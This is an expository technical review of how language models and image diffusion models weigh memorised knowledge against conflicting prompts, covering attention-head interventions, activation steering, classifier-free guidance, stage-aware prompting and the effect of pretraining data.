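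With the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found a decisive gap between the two capitals only in the second half of the network, but this method can miss information in earlier layers. *MicroLens* (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the word "Dallas", the logit lens detected "Texas" from layer 22, while a second method detected it from about layer 7. Replacing Texas with California inside the model at that word changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the model uses this information.

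### Memory heads and context heads

Early studies divided the important heads into memory heads, which support the memorised answer, and context heads, which support the answer in the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* found such heads in Pythia-1.4B by calculating how much each head contributed to the score difference, as in the table above. The researchers then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reverses and shrinks its effect. In the invented example, this would change the recalling head's −3.5 to +2.45.

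Across all the capitals prompts, this one change raised the rate of in-context answers to 88% and cut memorised answers to 4%. Making the model give more memorised answers was harder, and the method didn't always work on other data.

Jin's team tested PH3, a method that ranks attention heads by their effect on the answer and removes those that favour the unwanted source. On questions about capital cities, it raised the average rate of memorised answers in eight older models from 49.7% to 93.7%. When used to favour the context instead, it raised the rate of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

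The name "memory head" can be misleading, though. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that two important heads in GPT-2 small favoured the true answer mainly by lowering the score of the false one, and did little to recall the fact. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed that heads specialise in this way in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

### Heads that change roles

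These studies mostly used a single false sentence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) also used coherent false passages, and found that the same head can support memory in one kind of prompt and the context in the other. The table shows how knocking out each of four heads in Gemma 2B changed the probabilities of the two answers.

| Head removed | One false sentence: in-context | One false sentence: memorised | Coherent passage: in-context | Coherent passage: memorised |
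|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With a single false sentence, removing any of the four made the in-context answer more likely, so all four had been supporting the memorised answer. With a coherent passage, removing either of the last two made the in-context answer less likely. The effect of removing a whole attention block also varied with the prompt. Only six of the 26 blocks in Gemma 2B consistently made the memorised answer more likely when removed, across ordinary prompts, single false sentences and coherent passages.

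Combining more helpful changes also did not always produce a larger effect. With coherent passages, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head to remove raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

The researchers use a two-layer toy model to explain how this can happen. Its training includes two separate tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying a token that appeared earlier. A single head in the second layer can learn both. When a prompt contains the cues for both tasks, the model gives the memorised answer if

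e^C₁ · C₃ < e^C₂ · C₄

and otherwise copies. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how much each of these raises the score of its answer. With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies.

Copying also depends on a head in the first layer. If a researcher removes that head, the second-layer head switches from copying to recalling. If the researcher then removes the second-layer head too, because it looked like a context head in the original run, the model would lose the memorised answer.

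By contrast, *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* reports that knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from memory travel between tokens through distinct sets of heads. The evidence comes from probes, classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal numbers. Probes can show which heads carry information, while Li's knockouts measure how each head affects the final answer, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

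Surprisingly crude cues can lead a language model to copy an answer from the text it is given. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied ATLAS, a model that answers questions from retrieved text. When asked for Sweden's capital, ATLAS answered Milan after reading that Milan had become well known in Sweden, which doesn't mention capitals. When the text called Milan the capital without naming Sweden, ATLAS answered Stockholm, though with a probability of only 0.51. They argue that ATLAS has separate mechanisms for judging whether a text is relevant and for copying from it.

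### JuICE: running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to deal with heads that change roles. It chooses heads by scaling each one up or down on four example questions with different kinds of conflict and measuring the effect on the desired answer. It discards any head that does harm in any of these conditions and keeps the five or ten with the largest total gain.

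The model runs twice to answer a question. In the first run, it operates normally while the program saves the chosen heads' outputs. In the second, the program multiplies each saved output by a fixed positive or negative factor and adds the result to the head's new output. A factor of −1 cancels a head whose output has not changed, as a knockout would. If the head has switched from copying London to recalling Warsaw, its new output favours Warsaw, and subtracting the old output also lowers London's score.

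The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the aim was to give the true answer despite false text. "JuICE, one run" changes the heads directly, without using saved outputs. PH3 used 200 examples to choose its heads.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B, told to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
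| Gemma 2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2B, JuICE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to use memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE brought accuracy close to what it was without a conflict, although the heads were chosen using only questions about capitals. On Llama 2, PH3 did almost as well when the conflict came from a single false sentence, so the second run matters most for coherent passages.

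JuICE can also make a model follow the prompt. On five tests of this, it raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for PH3 and 51.2% for a form of contrastive decoding. But much of that gain came from one task, writing proverbs with an altered ending, where the score rose from 24.5% to 75.4%. The researchers had used that same task to choose the heads. The gain on the other four tests averaged about 16 points. On questions about altered passages, JuICE scored 35.3%, hardly better than the 33.4% from telling the model to use the passage.

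### Detecting and steering conflicts in questions and code

The table shows Bae and colleagues' results for each size of Llama 3 model, as percentages of replies. The remaining replies did neither or mixed the two.

| Conflict | Followed prompt: 1B | 3B | 8B | Kept default: 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False capital | 48 | 8 | 0.5 | 35 | 89 | 99 |
| False Olympic winner | 100 | 95 | 77 | 0 | 0.3 | 9 |
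| Python function removed | 5 | 16 | 17 | 95 | 84 | 83 |
| Python function replaced | 2 | 9 | 26 | 83 | 76 | 52 |
| Python operator removed | 5 | 8 | 11 | 95 | 92 | 89 |

Larger models kept more of their memorised answers on questions but followed the prompt more often on code. The paper's general conclusion that larger models stay closer to memory therefore holds only for the questions.

The difference may come from skill. To adopt a false capital, a model only has to copy a word, but to avoid a familiar function, it has to find another way to write the program. Among programs that avoided a removed function, about 25% of the 1B model's were correct, compared with 81% of the 8B model's. In these tests the prompt stated that the function could "no longer be called", so using it clearly violated the constraint. But the claim was often hard to believe, especially when it concerned one of Python's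 basic operators.

The researchers then trained probes on the residual stream to detect whether a reply relied on memory or on the prompt. At each layer, the probe computed

P = σ(a·h + b)

where h is the stream at the first generated token, a and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. On questions, accuracy rose from about 67% in the first layer to between 98% and 99% in the last. On code, it reached 100% in all three models.

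These scores are less impressive than they look. About 67% of the statements in the question data were conflicting, so always guessing "conflict" would match the first-layer score. The paper also describes the data as a mix of conflicting and true statements, which suggests that a probe could score well by recognising false statements without detecting which source the model would use.

A harder test was to train the probe on questions and apply it to code, where guessing would score 50%. The paper's headline figure of 80.65% comes from this test, but from only one layer of the 8B model. Three neighbouring layers scored between 56% and 73%, and accuracy elsewhere was mostly around 50%. In one layer of the 3B model it fell to 28%, so the pattern the probe had learned usually pointed to the wrong label in code. A more flexible probe scored only 50% at the 8B model's best layer. The evidence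 for a general internal signal of conflict is therefore weak.

Attention weights were no better as a guide, because they didn't match how often models followed each kind of statement. When the prompt attributed the false capital to the country's president, the models attended mainly to the word "The".

The researchers tested for a causal effect by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They took the average difference in the stream between conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. Among replies that had not already used the desired source, the success rate was the share that switched to it.

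Within a single task, the overall success rate ranged from 0% to 23%. Steering based on question probes switched 12.6% of the 8B model's code replies, compared with about 3% for the smaller models. In the abstract, 12.6% is the improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is the success rate itself, and there is no figure for the baseline. If random steering had switched 5% of the replies, for example, the improvement would be 7.6 points.

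### One direction for memory and context

Other studies have had more success with steering. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to use or ignore a false statement as instructed. They then replaced the outputs of some attention blocks with outputs from a run with the opposite instruction. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, although the answer became readable only around layer 24. The model apparently selected between the statement and its learned knowledge before it retrieved the answer.

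They next looked for a single direction in the stream that carries this choice. If u is the direction, with length 1, the value of the stream h along it is u·h. Steering sets this value to a chosen number c:

h_new = h + (c − u·h)u

Steering at c = 6 should make the model follow the prompt, and steering at c = −6 should make it use memory. The researchers counted a question as correct only if both settings gave the right answer. Steering the trained model scored 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. In the version without this extra training, steering along the same direction scored 73%, much better than the written instruction, so at least part of the mechanism existed without the training.

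Changing the value along u changes the model's answer, which is causal evidence that the model uses this direction. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.908 between how well a version of the model did the task and how far apart the two instructions placed the stream along u, though the correlation alone wouldn't show that the model uses the direction.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a simpler method that needs no training. They ran each question with and without a conflicting passage and averaged the stream at the last token for each condition. The difference between the two averages gave the steering direction. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave only the desired answer on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. The control applied a direction from a random split of the data at the same strength.

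| Model | Memorised: unsteered | Control | Steered | In-context: unsteered | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 32.2 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 33.5 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

The control had almost no effect, so the result depends on the specific direction rather than on disturbing the model in general. The method averaged about two points higher than JuICE both ways. It also did slightly better on average than the method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025), which steers many learned features of the stream instead of one direction.

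The direction may reflect the presence of a passage more than a conflict with memory. The researchers also computed directions from passages that supported the answer or had nothing to do with it. On one set of questions, steering with the conflict direction raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, but steering with the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%. The conflict direction was consistently stronger, as the researchers argue, but most of the effect on these questions didn't require a conflict.

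Steering also lowered accuracy on questions without any conflict, from 100% to between 81% and 98%. It failed to change the answer in some conflicts. When a prompt placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, for example, the model kept answering Africa even under strong steering towards memory.

The direction found in Llama 3.1 using NQ-Swap helped most on problems similar to those in NQ-Swap. With it, the model followed deliberately false retrieved documents 82% of the time, up from 62%, but its accuracy on a test of following detailed instructions rose only from 33.6% to 35.0%. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) applied Minder's method to other tasks in which learned expectations interfere and found almost no benefit. *The Direction of Ignorance* reports that the preference for common words has its own direction in the stream, and that weakening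 it improved performance on maths problems. A single control for every kind of prior therefore seems unlikely.

Artificial conflicts may also make a model's answers look easier to control than they are. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between two memorised facts and tried to switch the model's answer by replacing attention outputs. The best success rate fell from 62% on invented biographies to 43% on real facts for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 67% to 30% for OPT-2.7B.

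Successful steering doesn't establish how a model normally reaches its answer. In experiments on other tasks, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) replaced the stream at the final token with the stream from a prompt that had led to the correct behaviour. This had almost no effect, although steering at the same point worked. The steering must therefore have changed the answer without recreating the model's usual internal state. Lou's team likewise describe their direction as a useful control, not a complete account of how models choose between memory and the prompt.

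## How diffusion models settle a conflict during denoising

A diffusion model works on the whole image at every denoising step, whereas a language model can resolve a conflict between its prior and a constraint at a single token. The diffusion model's prior may therefore determine the scene long before the result is visible.

### Why layout comes first

Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that natural images vary far more in their broad areas of light and colour than in their fine texture, so a little noise is enough to hide the texture. Denoising reverses this order, so the broad areas emerge first.

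Suppose every picture shows either midday, with a brightness of +1, or night, with a brightness of −1, and the prior favours night by 9 to 1. The prompt asks for midday, and the model treats it as 100 to 1 evidence. If the noisy brightness is x and the noise level is σ, the odds on midday are

(100 / 9) × exp(2x / σ²)

At σ = 10, x is mostly noise. Values of 10 and −10 are both typical and change the odds by a factor of only about 1.2, so the odds favour midday by between 9 and 14 to 1. If the picture still drifts towards night, and x is −0.8 by the time σ has fallen to 0.5, the exponential is about 1/600. The prompt's effect on the odds hasn't changed, but the partly denoised picture now outweighs it, and the odds favour night by 54 to 1.

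This commitment doesn't in itself favour the prior, since a picture that had drifted towards midday would stay there just as firmly. The final picture is wrong when the early estimates lean towards the usual scene, because later steps preserve that mistake.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, tested how late a picture's subject can change. They added noise to photographs and had a diffusion model remove it without a prompt. After a little noise, only details changed. At roughly half of the full noising process, the subject changed abruptly, for example from a leopard to a wolf. The subject therefore seems to settle within a narrow range of noise levels, but describing denoising as "coarse to fine" is a simplification, because some details survived the change of subject. The wolf, for example, had eyes like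 the leopard's.

A more direct test is to interfere with the model partway through denoising. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few recognisable features, such as "dog" or "beach". In the first of 50 steps, these features predicted roughly where each object would end up (an overlap score, or IoU, of about 0.26), although the model's estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable.

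To test whether those positions could still change, the researchers strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. They also tried to change the style of the whole picture.

| Stage of denoising | Object ended up in the chosen quarter | Style moved towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Late | 23% | 78% |

Chance would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so late interventions on the layout had no effect and middle ones had little. This is causal evidence that the layout settles early. However, the early intervention was ten times as strong as the middle one and four times as strong as the late one, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The style figures are also generous, because any increase in similarity to the target counted as a success.

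### One prompt from start to finish

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, CVPR 2026) follows the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" through denoising. In the early steps, the model's estimate of the clean image already has the dark tones of night and a moon. In the middle steps, the animals take shape within that scene. The late steps add fine detail such as fur, and by then the model can no longer turn night into day.

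The researchers then replaced the wolf and the bat in the prompt with a dog and a bird for the first steps only, and switched to the original prompt afterwards. The finished picture showed a wolf and a bat at midday. The early steps had fixed a daytime scene but left the animals' identities open enough to change. Starting with a rat in place of the bat worked badly. Rats don't fly, so the early layout had no flying animal, and the model produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

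Both runs ended with the same prompt, so the difference in the sky must come from the early steps. This is only one example, but it tests the causal explanation more directly than comparing finished pictures from different methods does.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most image generators strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. The method follows from the earlier formula for weighing a constraint against a prior. For an image x and a prompt c, the formula is

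p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w

The sampler needs the slope of the log-probability (written ∇ log p), which shows how to change the image to make it more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p_w(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

At noise level σ, the network's estimate of the noise, ε, is approximately −σ times the slope. Substituting the second equation into the first and multiplying by −σ gives

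ε = ε(uncond) + w[ε(cond) − ε(uncond)]

Here ε(cond) is the estimate with the prompt and ε(uncond) is the estimate with an empty prompt. At w = 1 the model uses its ordinary conditional estimate, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, get both estimates from one network by removing the condition from a random share of the training examples. (Their w is one less than the w used here.) They note that the difference between two learned estimates need not match the gradient of any real classifier, so the sampler follows the weighted product only approximately.

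The same rule applies to the model's estimates of the clean image. In this invented example, the sky's brightness runs from −1 (black) to +1 (white), and the estimate with an empty prompt is 0.1. The actual prompt asks for midday, so a higher value fits the prompt better.

| Effect of the prompt | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the sky slightly brighter | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Makes no difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
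| Makes the sky darker | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

Guidance multiplies the difference the prompt makes, so in the first row it turns a weak response into a clear one. In the second row, there is no difference to multiply. If a model makes the same estimate for "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse", no value of w can make the word order determine which animal is in front. SDXL may be close to this case, since it drew much the same picture for both kinds of request in Malakouti and Kovashka's test.

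The third row shows the problem with the wolf prompt. The earlier formula separated the constraint from the rest of the request, but guidance uses the whole prompt as c, so it strengthens "howling" along with "midday". If "howling" darkens the sky more than "midday" brightens it, raising w makes the sky darker. At w = 5 the result is also outside the possible range, which helps explain why strong guidance produces harsh, oversaturated colours.

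*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) measures these drawbacks with a limit of ten network evaluations per picture. It also tests a schedule that keeps guidance weak at the start and end and strong in the middle. A lower FID is better, and a higher diversity score means the pictures vary more.

| Guidance | ImageReward | FID | Saturation | Diversity |
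|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3 throughout | 0.894 | 28.3 | 0.283 | 1.066 |
| w = 5 throughout | 0.806 | 29.3 | 0.408 | 1.101 |
| w = 7 throughout | 0.553 | 32.9 | 0.513 | 1.105 |
| w = 9 throughout | 0.223 | 39.0 | 0.574 | 1.081 |
| w = 9 with the schedule | 0.932 | 30.3 | 0.298 | 1.223 |

Quality clearly fell as the constant guidance weight w increased, although much of the drop came from taking so few steps. With 20 evaluations, w = 9 scored 0.820 on ImageReward. The diversity score hardly changed with w, contrary to the usual claim that stronger guidance makes pictures more alike. The schedule did raise the diversity score, and sample pictures of a clean bathroom varied more when early guidance was weak. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the loss of variety more plainly on artificial two-dimensional data, where guidance removed outliers but crowded the samples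 together.

The theory behind the schedule also suggests that stronger early guidance could make an override more likely when the user wants the rarer of two kinds of scene. Suppose a prompt leads the model to expect mostly night scenes and a few day scenes. In the early steps, guidance pulls the picture towards an exaggerated average of the two, which lies on the night side, so fewer runs reach a day scene. In the middle steps, guidance only moves the picture faster towards whichever scene it was already approaching. The researchers proved these effects for simple mixtures of distributions and did not test them on prompts that contradict a prior.

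Guidance seems to matter less in the later denoising steps. *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) switched guidance off partway through a 20-step run on ImageNet. Stopping after 6 steps weakened the results, while stopping after 12 or 16 made little difference.

### Contextual contradiction

A wolf can appear at midday, so the two concepts don't conflict directly. Huberman and colleagues call this kind of conflict a contextual contradiction, in which the model's prior ties concept A to concept C, and concept B contradicts C. When asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive, the model draws the butterfly on a flower, because it associates butterflies with flowers, which don't belong in a hive. It also associates dragons with fire, which interferes with drawing a dragon that blows water.

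Attention maps give some idea of how a learned prior can override the prompt. In "a howling wolf", "howling" is strongly linked to the wolf's mouth and also to the moon, which the prompt never mentions. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" are linked to the area around her hand, but "writing" dominates there and the model draws a pen. These maps are only a few examples, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention would remove the pen.

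Their method, Stage-Aware Prompting (SAP), generalises the dog-and-bird trick. Before denoising starts, GPT-4o receives the prompt and 20 worked examples. It writes a one-sentence explanation of any contradiction, generates up to three prompts and chooses the steps at which to switch between them. Its instructions assign layout and main colours to the first three steps, shape and pose to the next four, identity and material to the four after that, and fine detail to the rest.

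For "a lion is doing a handstand", the image model receives the prompt "a man is doing a handstand in the park" for steps 1 to 4, a prompt for "a man in a lion costume" doing a handstand for steps 5 and 6, and the lion prompt for steps 7 to 50. For a coin floating on water, the early prompt names a leaf instead of the coin, and for a blue Shrek, it names a blue ogre. The substitute has to match the final object in size and shape. When the prompt for a snowman in a desert left out the snowman until step 5, the desert had already filled the canvas and the snowman came out small.

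The tests of SAP used three sets of prompts: the 500 in Whoops!, which defy common sense; the 100 hardest of those; and the 40 in ContraBench, a new set with contextual contradictions. GPT-4o scored each picture from 1 to 5, and the scores were multiplied by 20.

| Method | What it changes | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | – | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
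| FLUX.1-dev | – | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| Ella | Adds a language model to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.1 | 45.2 | 55.2 |
| Annealing Guidance | Predicts a value of w for each step | 79.6 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| VL-DNP | Adds negative prompts during denoising | 82.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| R2F, on Stable Diffusion 3 | Alternates rare and common descriptions | 83.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| SAP, on Stable Diffusion 3 | Changes the prompt by stage | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
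| SAP, on FLUX.1-dev | Changes the prompt by stage | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |

SAP improved both base models, with the largest gains on the hard prompts. Still, a score of 62.1 corresponds to about 3 out of 5, which the grading instructions define as the right subjects with important attributes or actions missing or wrong. GPT-4o both wrote the stand-in prompts and graded the results, so human judgments are a useful check. In 1,464 judgments, 61 people preferred SAP's image to the alternative for matching the prompt in 70% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the other method, and for visual quality in 63% to 79%.

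The ablations used FLUX.1-dev on the hard prompts, where the full method scored 62.1. Removing the worked examples lowered the score to 48.0, and removing the written explanation lowered it to 46.5, hardly better than using no method. With two prompts instead of three, the method scored 60.3. Randomly shifting the switching points by up to one step made no difference, while shifting them by up to two steps lowered the score to 58.5.

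The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* reports that SAP still scored 59.5 when Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller language model, wrote the prompts. SAP did little harm on simple prompts without a contradiction, scoring 93.1 against 93.5 for plain FLUX. The researchers traced 63.3% of SAP's failures to a poor stand-in, 33.3% to limits of the image model and only 3.3% to bad timing. The image model typically failed on exact counts and orientations, such as a glove with six fingers or an upside-down bouquet.

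The gains support the idea that early steps decide the scene, because the model received the original prompt for most of the process and still drew something different. The evidence that unwanted associations cause the failures is weaker, because a man doing a handstand is easier to draw than a lion doing one, regardless of what the model associates with the word "lion". The ablations also leave out a useful control, in which GPT-4o rewrites the prompt once and the image model uses that version at every step. This would separate the benefit of timing from the benefit of clearer wording, which on its own raised GPT-Image-2.5's score in GenOlympiad.

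### Corrections to attention and the starting noise

Other methods keep the prompt and change the model's intermediate values. Attend-and-Excite, one of the first, checks during denoising whether each object in the prompt receives strong attention somewhere in the picture. If an object doesn't, the method adjusts the latent (the compressed, noisy picture the model is denoising) until it does.

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, propose that a strongly learned concept can take over a joint prompt. Among the pictures that a model accepts as "a cat and a dog", some show a large cat and barely any dog. Their method, CO3, makes such pictures less likely by dividing the probability under the joint prompt by the probability under each concept alone:

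p(x | cat and dog) / [p(x | cat) · p(x | dog)]

CO3 combines noise estimates with positive and negative weights, and steers most strongly away from whichever concept the current image most resembles. It does this only in the first 20% of the denoising steps.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rectify Then Diffuse*, intervene earlier still. Their method, RTD, runs the network once on the starting noise and records an attention map for each concept. It then scores the overlap between each pair of maps:

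overlap = Σ M₁M₂ / (Σ M₁ + Σ M₂ − Σ M₁M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the two maps, scaled from 0 to 1, and the sums run over all positions. If the maps are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0), the overlap is 1 / (1.5 + 1.5 − 1), or 0.5. If the second map is (0, 0.5, 1) instead, the overlap falls to about 0.09. RTD changes the starting noise once, by 2% of its length, in the direction that reduces the overlap, and then denoises as usual.

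Both papers used SDXL and included RareBench, a set of 120 prompts with unusual combinations such as a banana-shaped bottle. The table gives ImageReward scores for RareBench's three categories, and the overlap that remained at step 5.

| Method | Joined concepts | Relations | Complex prompts | Overlap at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.280 |
| R2F | −0.02 | 0.36 | 1.15 | 0.256 |
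| CO3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.232 |
| RTD | 0.45 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 0.208 |

RTD did best in every category and added only 6% to the running time, whereas CO3 more than doubled it. RTD intervenes only at the start, so its gains show that the starting noise affects whether an unusual combination survives, but not that overlap is the reason. The ablations don't include a push of the same size in a random direction, which would be a suitable control. R2F had less overlap than plain SDXL and did no better. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, RTD raised the average score for ordinary pairs of animals and objects only from 0.706 to 0.711.

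If a model leaves out the dog when asked for a cat and a dog, that isn't necessarily an override either, because the two animals often appear together and neither contradicts the other. Failures on the rare prompts are closer to an override. Dutta and colleagues report that CO3 still fails on some unrealistic prompts, and they attribute this to bias in what the model learned. CO3 can only recombine the model's own estimates, so it has the same limit as guidance.

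Boxes need a different correction because the object must go in a particular place. BoxDiff steers attention into the box, as in the earlier clock example. *Test-time Controllable Image Generation by Explicit Spatial Constraint Enforcement* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this works poorly when the object starts far from the box or the prompt asks for several objects of the same kind. Its method finds the region where the object is forming, copies that part of the latent into the box and fills the gap with material from a second denoising run. On layouts from COCO-Stuff, it improved layout consistency by 30% relative to earlier methods that need no training. Those layouts came from ordinary photographs, so the result shows better control but doesn't test whether the method can overcome a prior about where things belong.

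They also found that attention maps can be misleading. For a person in a wet suit, the map for "suit" matched the person's position better than the map for "person" did. A method that strengthens or moves the attention for one word may therefore affect the wrong object, and a map for "howling" that includes the moon suggests, but doesn't prove, that the word helped produce the moon.

### Models that generate image tokens one by one

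Some image models, like language models, produce a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch of the picture. They have no noise level, so the argument about broad shapes emerging first doesn't apply. If the model fills the picture from top to bottom, it draws the sky before the wolf. It can't go back to an earlier patch, so an early mistake still limits what follows, but a patch's position determines whether it comes early. SAP's schedule would make little sense here, because a stand-in used for the first tokens would affect the top of the picture instead of its overall layout.

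Guidance carries over more easily to models that generate image tokens one by one. The model computes each token's score with and without the prompt and combines the two scores with the same formula. The same limit applies, since the guidance weight w can only amplify an existing difference between the scores. Unusual scenes are hard for these models too. Janus-Pro, which is one of them, did worst on CF-World's altered scenes.

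## How training sets the balance

A model learns to respond to constraints during training, and steering and guidance adjust the strength of that response afterward. During pretraining, a language model learns facts and also learns to read new ones from the prompt. Later tuning can change whether it uses its stored facts or the prompt when they disagree.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts in pretraining

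Web text varies in too many ways at once for researchers to tell which of its properties matter. For *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore wrote their own text. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. During training, they regularly checked how well the model recalled these facts and how well it read facts about people it had never seen. They also gave it passages that contradicted what it had learned.

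When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt. Nothing earlier in the document could help it predict someone's university, so storing the answer was the only way to reduce its error. In a second version of the training data, each document described three people twice, in different words and with the paragraphs shuffled. The model still needed memory for the first mention of a fact, but it could copy the second. It learned to read from the prompt first, then to recall. But it followed the prompt in every kind of conflict between the prompt and its memory, even on facts it had memorized well, because earlier paragraphs had always been correct in training.

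The researchers next replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random ones. Copying was then right only about 99% of the time, so recalling a well-memorised fact could be more accurate. Early in training the model still followed the prompt, but it switched to the learned answer as its recall improved. Once recall was enough for most predictions, training did little to maintain copying, and by the end the model correctly copied facts about new people from the prompt only 31.5% of the time.

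Making some people much more common than others largely solved this problem. In the skewed version, the person at rank r appeared with frequency proportional to 1/r. With 50,000 people, the most common 5% get about 74% of the mentions and the rarest 5% get less than 0.5%. The model can't memorise the rare people well, so it has to keep reading. The table shows how accurately it read facts about new people at the end of training.

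| Facts altered in earlier paragraphs | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

When trained with skewed frequencies and 1% errors, the model tended to answer from memory about the most common people and from the prompt about the rarest. Skewed frequencies alone did not have this effect. In the researchers' fitted trends, the rate of memorised answers rose by about 33 percentage points between no confidence in a fact and full confidence when training included the errors, and by about 2 points when it did not.

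*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had found that skewed frequencies let a model keep both skills on a classification task. The role of repetition is also consistent with *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which links the formation of copying heads to how often and how reliably token pairs recur.

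The errors in Kim's experiment were always in the passage, while the true value appeared in nearly every other document about the same person. The model could therefore learn that its memory is right whenever it disagrees with the passage. A model might learn the opposite from text about facts that change, such as who holds the World Cup, because the newer passage is often right. The experiment didn't include such facts.

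Versions of Pythia saved during pretraining show a similar sequence. The model learned to use information in the prompt before it learned to recall facts, and it relied more on the prompt at first and more on memory later. The largest models ended up relying on memory the most, in line with the size trend on the capitals test. Pythia's web text presumably contains repetition, errors and rare facts, but the researchers did not retrain the model with any of these removed, so the resemblance is only indirect support.

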